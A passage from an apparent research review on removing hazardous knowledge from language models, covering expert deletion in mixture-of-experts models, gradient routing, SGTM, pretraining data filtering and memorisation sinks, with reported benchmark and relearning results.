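| Model | WMDP-Bio: original → unlearned → fine-tuned | WMDP-Cyber: original → unlearned → fine-tuned |
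|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% → 41.6% → 78.8% | 57.6% → 31.8% → 43.5% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% → 33.3% → 81.0% | 58.9% → 30.9% → 44.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% → 48.5% → 71.5% | 50.8% → 30.9% → 37.6% |

Fine-tuning brought back between 76% and 95% of the lost biology accuracy, although the data contained little biology. In cybersecurity, the only WMDP subject on which Zhuang and Zhu tested their methods, it brought back between a third and a half. The same fine-tuning barely changed the original models' cybersecurity scores, so it probably restored old knowledge more than it taught new facts.

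GRIP's forgetting may last longer than the control's, because the control freezes the routers, which still lets the routing drift, and because GRIP changes the experts in all layers. But GRIP solves a problem that only MoE models have, and its results approach those of unlearning in dense models, which have no router for unlearning to alter instead of removing knowledge. In dense models, Deeb and Roger's relearning test still brought back most of the forgotten facts.

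## Deleting experts from a model that has very many small ones

Deleting an expert from an ordinary MoE model would remove much more than one subject. If each expert handled a single concept, a developer could delete the experts for one subject and keep the rest. Such a model would need far more experts per layer than current models have, and each would have to be very small.

### Building experts from shared halves

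*Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) introduced PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval), a layer in which each expert is a single neuron. The layer uses product keys to find the best experts for each token, as a memory layer does to find slots. In the experiments, a PEER layer with 1,048,576 experts replaced one feed-forward layer in the middle of each model. At the larger of two training budgets, perplexity on web text was 16.45, compared with 17.12 for a layer of 128 large experts, 17.36 for a memory layer and 18.31 for an ordinary layer. PEER was designed for efficiency and continual learning, not for deletion.

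PEER stores every expert separately, which takes a lot of memory. If the model's vectors have 2,048 numbers, a million experts need 2 × 2,048 × 1,048,576 parameters, or about 4.3 billion per layer. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, avoid this by building experts from interchangeable halves. In the simpler of their two versions, each layer stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves. Expert (i, j) joins input half i to output half j:

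Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ · σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Each of the 512 input halves can join any of the 512 output halves, so each layer has 262,144 experts. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, Uᵢ turns a vector of 2,048 numbers into 16 numbers, and Vⱼ turns 16 numbers back into 2,048. Each half therefore has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, and all 1,024 halves have about 33.6 million. If the experts were the same size but shared no weights, they would need 17.2 billion. Doubling the number of halves doubles the parameters but quadruples the experts, so the parameter count grows with the square root of the number of experts.

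Two routers score the halves separately, and an expert's score is the product of its halves' scores. Suppose that for one token, input halves 3 and 8 score 0.7 and 0.3, and output halves 20 and 49 score 0.6 and 0.4. The token then uses four experts: (3, 20) with weight 0.42, (3, 49) with 0.28, (8, 20) with 0.18 and (8, 49) with 0.12. A single pair of routers can't select (3, 20) and (8, 49) without also selecting the other two, so Monet runs several pairs in parallel and adds up the results. An extra loss term pushes the routers to concentrate each token's score on few halves, which should make the experts more specialised.

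The design slightly reduces quality. Park and colleagues trained Monet and LLaMA-style models of similar size on the same 100 billion tokens. Across eight benchmarks, the better version of Monet averaged 47.8% with 1.4 billion parameters, and the LLaMA-style model averaged 48.4% with 1.3 billion. At the other two sizes, the gap was about one point. With five worked examples in the prompt, the gap ranged from 0.7 to 1.7 points.

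Monet also needs about 8% more computation than the LLaMA-style model. *Monet Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, notes that the model computes all the halves for every token and then discards most of the results. It therefore gives up the usual efficiency advantage of MoE models.

### Assigning experts to subjects

Park and colleagues don't assign subjects to the experts during training. Afterward, they measure how strongly the routers favor each expert on questions from 14 subject areas. They assign an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject is at least twice its probability for any other. An expert whose highest probabilities are 0.4% for biology and 0.15% for health would count as a biology expert, but it would be a generalist if its probability for health were 0.25%.

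The 1.4-billion-parameter model shares its routing across groups of four layers, which leaves six groups with 262,144 experts each. The rule assigned 2.5% of these experts to biology and 7.5% to history. About two thirds were generalists.

Park and colleagues use the same rule for programming languages in a version of Monet trained on code. For toxicity, they calculate the correlation between each expert's routing score and the toxicity of the text, and delete the experts whose correlation is above a chosen threshold.

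Some of the resulting experts have clear themes, such as US states or chemical compounds. Others seem to respond to spelling. One "biology" expert is active on the fragment "tort" in "tortoise", but also in "tortilla" and "tortured". A "math" expert responds to the beginnings of "million" and "centimeters". According to the explainer, the paper doesn't measure how many experts have a clear meaning.

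### What the deletions changed

For the subject test, Park and colleagues deleted one subject's experts at a time and reran MMLU. They tried similar deletions in three other models. The table gives averages over the 14 deletions, in percentage points.

| Model | Deleted parts | Fall on the target subject | Fall on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet, 1.4 billion parameters | Experts assigned to the subject | 2.7 | 0.2 |
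| LLaMA-style, 1.3 billion | Neurons assigned to the subject | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| OLMoE, 6.9 billion | The expert most active on the subject | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | Sparse autoencoder features for the subject | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Monet's deletions were by far the most selective, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage. The Gemma test replaced the model's activity with a sparse autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which alone lowered scores by nearly four points. Suppressing the chosen features lowered the target scores by only 0.3 points more on average. In OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model, no expert passed the two-to-one test, so Park and colleagues used a cruder rule. They also suppressed about 6% of the LLaMA-style model's neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts.

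Monet kept most of its knowledge after the deletions. Its average score beforehand was 35.2%, only about ten points above guessing, and a typical deletion removed roughly a quarter of that margin. Chemistry fell to chance level, from 29.6% to 24.1%, but biology fell only from 40.5% to 35.8%. History lost more experts than any other subject, but its score fell only 2.1 points. Some of these figures are also noisy. Engineering, for example, has 145 questions, so its 4.1-point fall amounts to six answers.

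The effects were much larger in the code model. The scores below are pass@100, which estimates how often at least one of 100 attempts at a problem passes its tests.

| Language | Experts deleted | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.6% | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 points |
| C++ | 4.1% | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 points |
| Java | 5.2% | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 points |
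| JavaScript | 11.1% | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 points |
| Lua | 3.1% | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 points |
| PHP | 3.4% | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 points |

These results may partly reflect how easily a model can switch programming languages. Without its Python experts, the model answered one Python exercise with a shell script and another with a C++-style program. Either answer fails the tests even if the model still knows how to solve the problem. Of the Python experts that Park and colleagues describe, one responds to punctuation before common text-handling commands and another to the word "from" at the start of an import. Deleting experts like these could stop the model from writing Python without removing much of what it knows about programming.

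In the toxicity experiment, the model generated 25 continuations for each prompt, and a classifier checked whether at least one was toxic. Before deletion, 92.6% of toxic prompts produced at least one toxic continuation. Deleting 4.1% of the experts reduced this to 76.8% without changing the average score on the eight general benchmarks. Deleting 14.4% reduced it to 56.4%, but the benchmark average fell from 47.8% to 46.7%. On ToxiGen, a second toxicity test, deleting 5.4% of the experts lowered the average score for hateful prompts from 0.64 to 0.50. Neither the code experiment nor the toxicity experiment included another model for comparison.

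### Whether the deleted experts held the knowledge

A lower score after deletion shows that the model was using the deleted part, not that the knowledge was stored there. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* gives an example from a simulated chip that runs old video games. Removing certain transistors stopped only Donkey Kong from starting, but those transistors are not specific to that game. They perform simple operations, such as addition, that it happens to need.

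The inference has a more basic problem in Monet, because the experts have no weights of their own. Each expert is a pair of halves, and each half belongs to 512 different experts. One of the paper's authors told the explainer's writer that deletion works by calculating the scores of all pairs and masking the chosen ones. The halves stay in the model. In the group of layers that lost the most biology experts, the mask covered 9,660 pairs, enough to completely disable fewer than 20 of the 1,024 halves in each layer. The other halves can still contribute to biology questions through different pairs.

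Deleting an expert in Monet therefore only suppresses it, and its parameters stay in the model. Anyone who has the weights can restore the deleted experts by running the model without the mask, which is also faster. Deleting the two halves that make up an expert would remove parameters, but it would also damage hundreds of other experts.

A random-deletion control would show whether the choice of experts matters, and the 14 subject deletions partly serve as one. The biology score fell by 4.7 points without the biology experts, by 2.4 without the chemistry experts, and by at most 1.2 after any other deletion. A general loss of capacity can't explain that pattern. But the biology experts are by definition more active on biology questions than on others, so masking them disrupts the model's answers to those questions most, whatever the experts contain.

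A stricter control would delete random experts that together receive the same share of the routing on biology text. It would also need several random draws, because *Generic Expert Coverage for Pruning Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) finds that a single draw can be misleading. One possible reason is that a few experts in ordinary MoE models have an outsized influence. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) traces activations up to 100,000 times larger than normal to a handful of experts, and these activations persist through nearly all the later layers. Deleting one of those experts could disrupt the model's performance on every subject.

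The outcome also depends on what replaces the deleted expert. *RAZOR* (2026) describes how the remaining experts are weighted more heavily after a deletion and how the router may bring in another expert. Deleting an important expert can have little visible effect if the substitute is good, and a poor substitute can make the loss look worse than it is.

Park and colleagues report no relearning test and no random-deletion control like the one Jin and colleagues use for their removable experts. In a relearning test with the mask in place, Monet might recover the forgotten facts quickly, because the surviving pairs use nearly all the same halves as the deleted ones.

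A model could also store knowledge in combinations of experts. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on models based on PEER and Monet, gives an example with two features. One alone stands for "dog", the other alone for "cat", and both together for "bird". If experts worked like this, no expert would have the label "bird", and deleting either one would damage two concepts. The models in the progress report, which have fewer than a billion parameters, have formed groups of experts for subjects such as code and biomedical text, but the author has not yet shown that individual experts stand for single concepts.

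### Deletion in models with larger experts

Deleting experts can selectively reduce a model's ability in one subject even when the experts aren't tiny. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025), which is mainly about compression, includes an experiment that deletes the experts in a large MoE model that rank among the top 128 for one subject but not for any other. Deleting the maths experts lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 77.1% to 67.3%. Deleting the science experts lowered the score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 70.9% to 59.1%. Scores outside the target subject changed by at most 2.3 points. As with Monet, the model kept most of its ability in the target subject.

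The neurons that matter most for a subject are also spread beyond a small group of experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranks the neurons in six models and reports that a tenth of the experts held between 53% and 84% of the top 1% of neurons for a subject. Ablating a subject's top neurons showed that the model relies on them, but other neurons may hold copies of the same knowledge.

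Training can also encourage whole groups of experts to specialise. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) routes all the tokens in a document to experts from a shared pool, which varies between documents. Documents on similar subjects then tend to use similar pools, even without subject labels. A model trained this way, with 128 experts per layer and 14 billion parameters, matched an ordinary MoE model on MMLU (42.8% against 42.4%), though it was slightly worse at tasks that require written answers. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts for each subject lowered its accuracy by about one point, compared with about ten for the ordinary model.

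This shows that a quarter of the experts is enough to answer questions on a subject, but the other three quarters may also store knowledge of it. Unlearning needs the opposite test, in which the relevant quarter is deleted and the model is tested on the subject with the remaining experts.

*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) deletes whole experts in order to unlearn. It builds an MoE model from models trained separately for different domains, using their feed-forward layers as the experts and averaging their other parameters. Deleting an expert removes one domain's feed-forward layers, but the averaged attention layers still contain that domain's contribution. For complete unlearning, the developer would have to recalculate the average from the remaining models. The knowledge is separated by domain because the models were trained separately, not because a router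 learned to sort it by subject.

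## Reserving parameters for unwanted knowledge during pretraining

Developers can use gradient masking to choose where a network stores its knowledge of a subject. They reserve some neurons for the subject before training and delete them at the end. This requires labels that mark which documents are about the subject, and with perfect labels developers could filter those documents out instead. The case for reserved parameters therefore depends mainly on how badly filtering works when the labels are wrong.

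### The trouble with labels

A filter can miss hazardous documents or discard harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues quote 98% recall (the share of hazardous documents caught) and 44% precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous) from *Deep Ignorance*. These figures are for the keyword blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used as the first stage of their filter, not for a classifier. The blocklist has 6,178 terms, including "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", which are also common in harmless biology.

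The 44% is a low estimate of the blocklist's precision, because many of the test documents were web pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it was bound to flag the harmless ones again. On test documents drawn only from WMDP's collections of papers, its precision was 58%. For the last phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding a second stage, in which a classifier rechecked the flagged documents. This cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0% without making the filter less effective. On biological-threat questions that are hard to guess from the answer options, the resulting model scored 33.9%, compared with 34.7% for the blocklist alone and 43.2% without filtering. Even using both stages throughout training would have added less than 1% to the compute required.

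Missed documents are harder to deal with, because developers can't easily find out how many there are. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, for example, had no labelled documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* they tested their classifiers on synthetic ones. The best classifier, a large language model given written instructions, scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

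When Chen and colleagues added the large model as a second step, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. The filter they finally chose lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Documents the filter missed may explain some of the remaining above-chance accuracy, but harmless science text and lucky guesses may also contribute. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions.

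### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the unwanted text in training and controlling which parameters it changes. After a model makes a prediction, training sends an error signal backwards through the network to compute each parameter's gradient. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by chosen weights at chosen points, without changing the prediction. The weights can differ from one training example to the next.

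Let g(v) be the signal that reaches some part v of the network, such as a neuron. Then

g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

where u runs over the parts that directly use v's output, and α(v,u) is the weight on the connection between them. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. Suppose a neuron feeds two others, which send back signals of 3 and 2. It would normally receive 5, but if the developer sets the first α to 0, it receives only 2.

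In a small demonstration on a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues let the error signal pass through only one of the numbers in the hidden state, from layer 6 to layer 18, wherever the next word was "California". After training, that number was linked most strongly to "California", as intended, but routing this one word had also linked the number to "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Shifting the number by a fixed amount made the model write about California and other states.

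### Expand, Route, Ablate

To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing in a procedure they called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the feed-forward layers before training.
2. Route: train the model from scratch on all the text. For words typical of the forget set, reduce or reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers, while the new neurons learn normally.
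3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

The main experiment used a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about 20% of the total. Cloud and colleagues added 64 neurons to each of five layers and set the routing according to how typical each word was of the forget set. For "tree", the weight on updates to the original neurons was −0.75, so training made them worse at predicting the word. For "bird", which is about four times as common in forget stories as in others, the weight works out to 0.27. For "mom", it was almost 1, the weight used in ordinary training.

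They labelled varying shares of the forget stories and treated the rest as part of the retain set. After removal, they measured how much worse the model predicted forget stories, both immediately and after retraining on 64 of them. Whenever some labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more than RMU or data filtering on both measures. When every forget story was labelled, filtering withstood retraining best, and Expand, Route, Ablate did no better than RMU after they accounted for the general damage it did to the model.

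That damage was considerable, and it grew with the amount of routed text. One story about a kind girl called Lily, which had nothing to do with trees, included the phrase "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty". Removing the extra neurons from a control model trained without routing made almost no difference, so deleting neurons did not by itself cause the damage.

Cloud and colleagues then tried a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They trained it on 13 billion tokens of educational web text plus about half of WMDP's biology forget set, and routed 20 tokens, among them "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose above its level before the deletion.

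| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology papers | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Virology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

The second row is good evidence that the removal reached beyond the chosen words. But the deletion alone hurt ordinary text more than virology. The selectivity appeared only after further training, which treated the two kinds of text unequally. The repair used about 4 million tokens of ordinary text, while the retraining on virology used two papers, repeated for 20 steps. After a reader pointed this out, the team repeated the test, this time retraining on the original training mix, which included some virology. The gap for virology was then about 0.1.

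### Absorption

Why would routing work when half the labels are missing? The unlabelled forget stories update every neuron, so one would expect the original neurons to learn about trees from them. Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption:

1. The labelled examples teach the reserved neurons to recognise the subject.
2. The reserved neurons are also active on unlabelled examples, and help to predict them.
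3. The prediction error on those examples is therefore already small, which leaves the other neurons little to learn.

The usual training loss illustrates the third step. Its gradient with respect to the model's score for the correct next word is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that word. If p is 0.1, the gradient is −0.9. If the reserved neurons have already raised p to 0.9, the gradient is −0.1, so the rest of the network gets a ninth of the signal.

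A rival design supports this explanation. Each layer had two separate feed-forward networks, one for labelled forget stories and one for everything else, and only one was active at a time. This ruled out the second step, and the design failed whenever any labels were missing, because the network for everything else learned about trees from the unlabelled stories while the other network was inactive.

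Cloud and colleagues also suggest that routing could remove abilities that filtering can't, because a model may learn much of a dangerous skill from harmless text. In one experiment, a network trained only on images of the digits 5 to 9 learned an encoding that also allowed accurate reconstruction of 0 to 4, so filtering out a digit did not keep the network from representing it. When they trained on all the digits with routing and a penalty that kept the encoding sparse, the error for 0 to 4 in the protected half of the encoding was four times that for 5 to 9. However, training on 5 to 9 alone with a similar penalty and no routing already made the error for 0 to 4 about two and a half times that for 5 to 9, so the penalty probably accounts for much of the difference.

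### The three rules of SGTM

Shilov and colleagues developed the idea further in December 2025 with SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). It reserves both feed-forward neurons and attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, in every block of the transformer. Each training text then falls under one of three rules:

| Training text | During prediction | Parameters that it updates |
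|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | The whole network is active | Reserved parameters only |
| Labelled retain | Reserved parameters are set to zero | All other parameters |
| Unlabelled | The whole network is active | All parameters |

Only texts the classifier is confident about are labeled, and the doubtful ones go into the third group. The method relies on absorption for that group, because a missed biology article can update the whole model. The rule for retain text trains the model to work without the reserved parameters, so that it needs no repair after they are set to zero at the end.

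The embeddings normally count as ordinary parameters, and labelled forget text does not update them. But in the bilingual experiment below, text in both languages updated them, because Spanish has many word pieces that rarely appear in English text.

### Where to put the mask

For labelled forget text, SGTM computes all the gradients as usual, then sets those of the ordinary parameters to zero. Gradient routing, as Cloud and colleagues applied it to language models, blocks the error signal at the neurons' outputs (activations). A small example shows that the two methods are not equivalent.

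An example network has two blocks, each with one ordinary neuron and one reserved neuron. Each neuron has an input weight and an output weight, and each block adds its neurons' weighted outputs. All eight weights are 1, and the network's input is 1. The first block therefore produces 1 + 1 = 2, and the second produces 2 + 2 = 4.

Suppose a forget example should give 5, and the loss is ½(output − 5)². The error signal at the output is 4 − 5 = −1. Raising any one weight by a tiny amount raises the output by twice that amount, so every weight has a gradient of −2. The two kinds of mask change these gradients as follows:

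| Weight | No mask | Mask on parameter gradients (SGTM) | Mask on activation gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 2, ordinary neuron, input | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Block 2, ordinary neuron, output | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Block 2, reserved neuron, both | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Block 1, ordinary neuron, input | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Block 1, ordinary neuron, output | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Block 1, reserved neuron, both | −2 | −2 | −1 |

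Blocking the signal at an ordinary neuron protects its input weight but not its output weight, because the signal travels backwards and reaches the output weight first. Blocking also means that only half of the signal gets through the second block to the first, so even the reserved neuron in the first block receives the wrong gradient.

Now take one training step, changing each weight by −0.05 times its gradient. Both networks improve on the forget example, to 4.88 with SGTM and 4.97 with the activation mask. Then delete the reserved neurons. The SGTM network gives 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, exactly what it would have given before the step. The other gives 1.1 × 1.05, or about 1.16, so its ordinary weights have learned something from the forget example. (In a real transformer, part of the signal also bypasses each block, so the loss of signal would be smaller.)

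Shilov and colleagues also compared such variants in the Wikipedia experiment described below. When they applied the activation mask to only some of the layers, the final model was about as good as a filtered model a fifth of the way through its training. Another variant kept SGTM's mask but let all text update the output weights. It did better on the text to be retained, but for a given level of retained ability it forgot less biology than SGTM or ordinary filtering. Both results agree with those from the toy network.

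### Removing Spanish when some of it has no label

In a first full test of SGTM, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a bilingual model. They translated TinyStories, a collection of English children's stories, into Spanish and trained a 64-million-parameter model on 1.2 billion tokens from both versions. In each block, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. They labeled a quarter of the English stories "retain" and left the rest unlabeled. They then removed the "forget" label from a growing share of the Spanish stories to simulate a classifier missing them.

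Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which would exaggerate how much it has forgotten. The researchers therefore trained a single correction for each vocabulary entry before measuring the loss, and did the same for the filtered models.

Filtering got worse quickly once a little Spanish slipped through, while SGTM got worse slowly. SGTM forgot more Spanish than filtering at every level of missing labels above zero, and it beat the older form of gradient routing on both languages throughout. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM forgot nearly as much as a perfect filter. Its final English performance was slightly worse than the filtered model's, about equal to what that model had reached after 80% of its training.

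Shilov and colleagues compared the two methods at points in training where they were equally good at English, because a model that is worse at English might simply be worse at everything. SGTM was worse at Spanish at every one of these points. In further tests, they also deliberately mislabelled some English stories as Spanish. SGTM's advantage in forgetting was largest when the simulated classifier caught 40% to 80% of the Spanish, and filtering could match SGTM only by catching all of it.

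### Measuring the leakage

The same experiment gives a measure of how much the unlabelled Spanish taught the parameters that remain:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would bring an ordinary model to the same Spanish loss) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With data filtering, leakage is always 100%, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

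In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more at every level tested. If that trend continued, SGTM would work with less accurate labels as models grow. But these models were all very small and covered only an eightfold range of sizes, so they are weak evidence about larger ones. The larger models also trained on more text, while the number of reserved neurons and heads per block stayed the same, so size was not the only thing that changed. The leakage figures also use losses without the vocabulary correction, which may make the forgetting look more thorough than it was.

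To check whether absorption causes the low leakage, Shilov and colleagues fed new stories to a model trained with perfect labels, with all the masks off. They measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters, relative to the parameters' size. Spanish stories would mainly change the reserved parameters, and English stories the others. Absorption predicts this pattern, at least once the reserved region has specialised.

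The evidence most relevant to leakage is weaker, because the ordinary parameters received updates of nearly the same size from both languages. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates probably matters too, but they didn't measure it.

### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Labels for real text are messier than labels for a translated corpus. For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label each article with one topic, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They added no artificial labeling errors because articles filed under medicine or geography may also contain biology.

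They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. With both filters, the models trained more on the remaining articles to make up for the removed ones. SGTM reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block, which comes to about 4 million parameters, or under 2% of the model.

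To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each into a compute penalty. They trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted a curve, loss = a × C⁻ᵇ, where C is training computation. They used the curve to calculate how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 95% means that an ordinary model would need only 5% of the computation.

| Method | Biology (should be high) | Related subjects (should be low) | General subjects (should be low) |
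|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | About 6% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general subjects, because more of their training covered those subjects. SGTM did slightly worse than the ordinary model, with a penalty of about 6% (an appendix also gives 5%), but it removed the most biology while keeping much of the medicine and chemistry that the strict filter lost. Shilov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with military topics.

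SGTM's advantage over filtering is smaller here than with Spanish. All three methods left the model with no more knowledge of biology than an ordinary model gains in the first 5% of training, and the weak filter did so with much less harm to related subjects. A developer who wanted to lose as little medical knowledge as possible might reasonably choose the weak filter. But at any given level of ability in the related subjects, SGTM left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did.

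The loss rose moderately across a wide range of words in the biology articles. The average loss would have been misleading if the increase had instead come from a few words becoming almost impossible to predict while the rest stayed easy.

The SGTM model never acquired much of the biology knowledge that the deletion appears to remove. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, even though it had trained on all the biology articles. The two per cent of parameters that learned from labelled articles alone had not learned the subject well.

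This matters a great deal, but only to a developer who wants a full version for vetted researchers as well as a model without biology. For that purpose, Shilov and colleagues loosened the rules by reserving 256 neurons per block and letting biology articles also update the embeddings and the feed-forward layers' output weights. The penalty on biology was then 30% before the deletion and 88% after it. The full version was much better, but the restricted one had somewhat more biology knowledge than a filtered model.

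### What it took to relearn biology

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the models predicted biology as well as the ordinary model did. They applied RMU to the ordinary model as a fourth case.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
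| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM was trained on all the articles labelled as biology, yet it took at least as long to catch up as the filtered models, which were trained on none of them. RMU recovered much faster, which suggests that most of its biology knowledge was still in the weights.

To test whether SGTM was slow only because it was a weaker model in general, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints of the two filtered models, at 8,500 and 8,000 of about 9,700 training steps. At those points the filtered models were no better than SGTM on general subjects.

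SGTM now needed about as many steps as the weak filter, and it stayed ahead of the strict filter for only about the first 100 steps. General weakness may therefore explain SGTM's narrow lead over the weak filter. It can't explain the gap between SGTM and RMU, because the fully trained filtered models were better than SGTM on general subjects and still needed more than six times as many tokens as RMU.

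During recovery in the matched comparison, SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, and then the two followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues think that SGTM erased some of the biology knowledge only superficially, which would make that part quick to recover. Deeb and Roger's relearning test could show how much biology knowledge was left, but Shilov's team did not run it.

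### How far the results carry

The largest SGTM model has 254 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model, and is a plain transformer instead of a mixture of experts. Spanish and Wikipedia biology stand in for dangerous knowledge, which would also make up a much smaller share of real training data than 3.7%. Shilov and colleagues report all results as losses because models this small can't answer enough WMDP questions to give meaningful scores. A model with a high loss on biology articles would probably fail such questions, but nobody has checked at this size. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an SGTM model, like a filtered one, could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

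Later work extended the approach to larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each with several removable modules. Deleting a module still gave results close to those of filtering.

It is less clear whether missing labels become a more serious problem as models grow. Shilov and colleagues argue that they do, citing a study of data poisoning in which the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant across model sizes. If the same is true of ordinary documents, larger models will need ever more accurate filters. But attackers write poisoned documents for maximum effect, so the finding may not apply to a stray paragraph about viruses in a news article.

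The best evidence on the other side comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine. Their classifier flags individual tokens, so a document can stay in training without its medical passages. Filtering worked better on larger models, even with imperfect labels. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the flagged tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

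Rathi and Radford agree that filtering is very sensitive to label errors, but they found that a poor classifier can still make a good filter if the developer sets it to flag more text and has enough computation for pretraining. Flagging more text also discards some harmless text, much as the strict filter discarded medicine and chemistry in the Wikipedia experiment. Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM only with filters that remove whole articles, so it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain against a filter that works token by token.

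## Separate removable parameters for individual documents or facts

SGTM reserves one region of the network for a whole subject, but many deletion requests are much narrower. A publisher may object to one book, or a person may want one page about them removed. Developers can't know before training which documents they will be asked to remove, so every document would need its own removable parameters. There are far more documents than neurons, so documents have to share neurons.

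### Why memorised text is hard to cut out afterwards

Language models often learn repeated documents word for word. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether a developer can find the neurons responsible for this in a finished model and ablate them. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on 20,000 children's stories once each and on 100 stories 128 times each. For comparison, they trained another model with strings of random tokens added to the repeated stories.

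Two existing localisation methods removed only part of the memorised text. They damaged the model more when the memorised text was an ordinary story than when it included a random string, probably because a model can store a random string apart from its knowledge of language but memorises a story by adjusting the same features it uses to predict other stories.

Ghosal and colleagues proved that gradient descent favors this kind of reuse in a simplified linear network, because it tends towards solutions with a small sum of squared weights. For example, one change of 2 in an unused direction adds 4 to that sum. Four changes of 0.5 to existing weights also total 2, but they add only about 1 if those weights are small.

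They then tried gradient masking in the style of Cloud and colleagues, letting repeated stories update only a reserved set of neurons and other stories only the rest. The model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model even before the ablation, because most of its neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Ablating the reserved neurons made its predictions worse still, and this extra damage grew as training went on.

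The damage arises because the reserved neurons are active on all text, though only some of it updates them. Suppose the correct output for an ordinary story is 1 and the reserved neurons contribute 0.2. The other neurons then learn to produce 0.8, so removing the reserved neurons leaves an output of 0.8 instead of 1. SGTM guards against this by switching off its reserved parameters for text labelled "retain".

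### How memorisation sinks collect repeated text

Memorisation sinks are neurons that are active only for certain documents. In the main small experiment, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward layer were shared and the other 30% formed a pool of sinks. Training treated each document as follows:

1. Use the document's ID number to choose 30% of the sinks. The choice looks random, but the same document always gets the same sinks.
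2. Switch off all the other sinks.
3. Predict the text with the shared neurons and the chosen sinks, and let the gradient update both.

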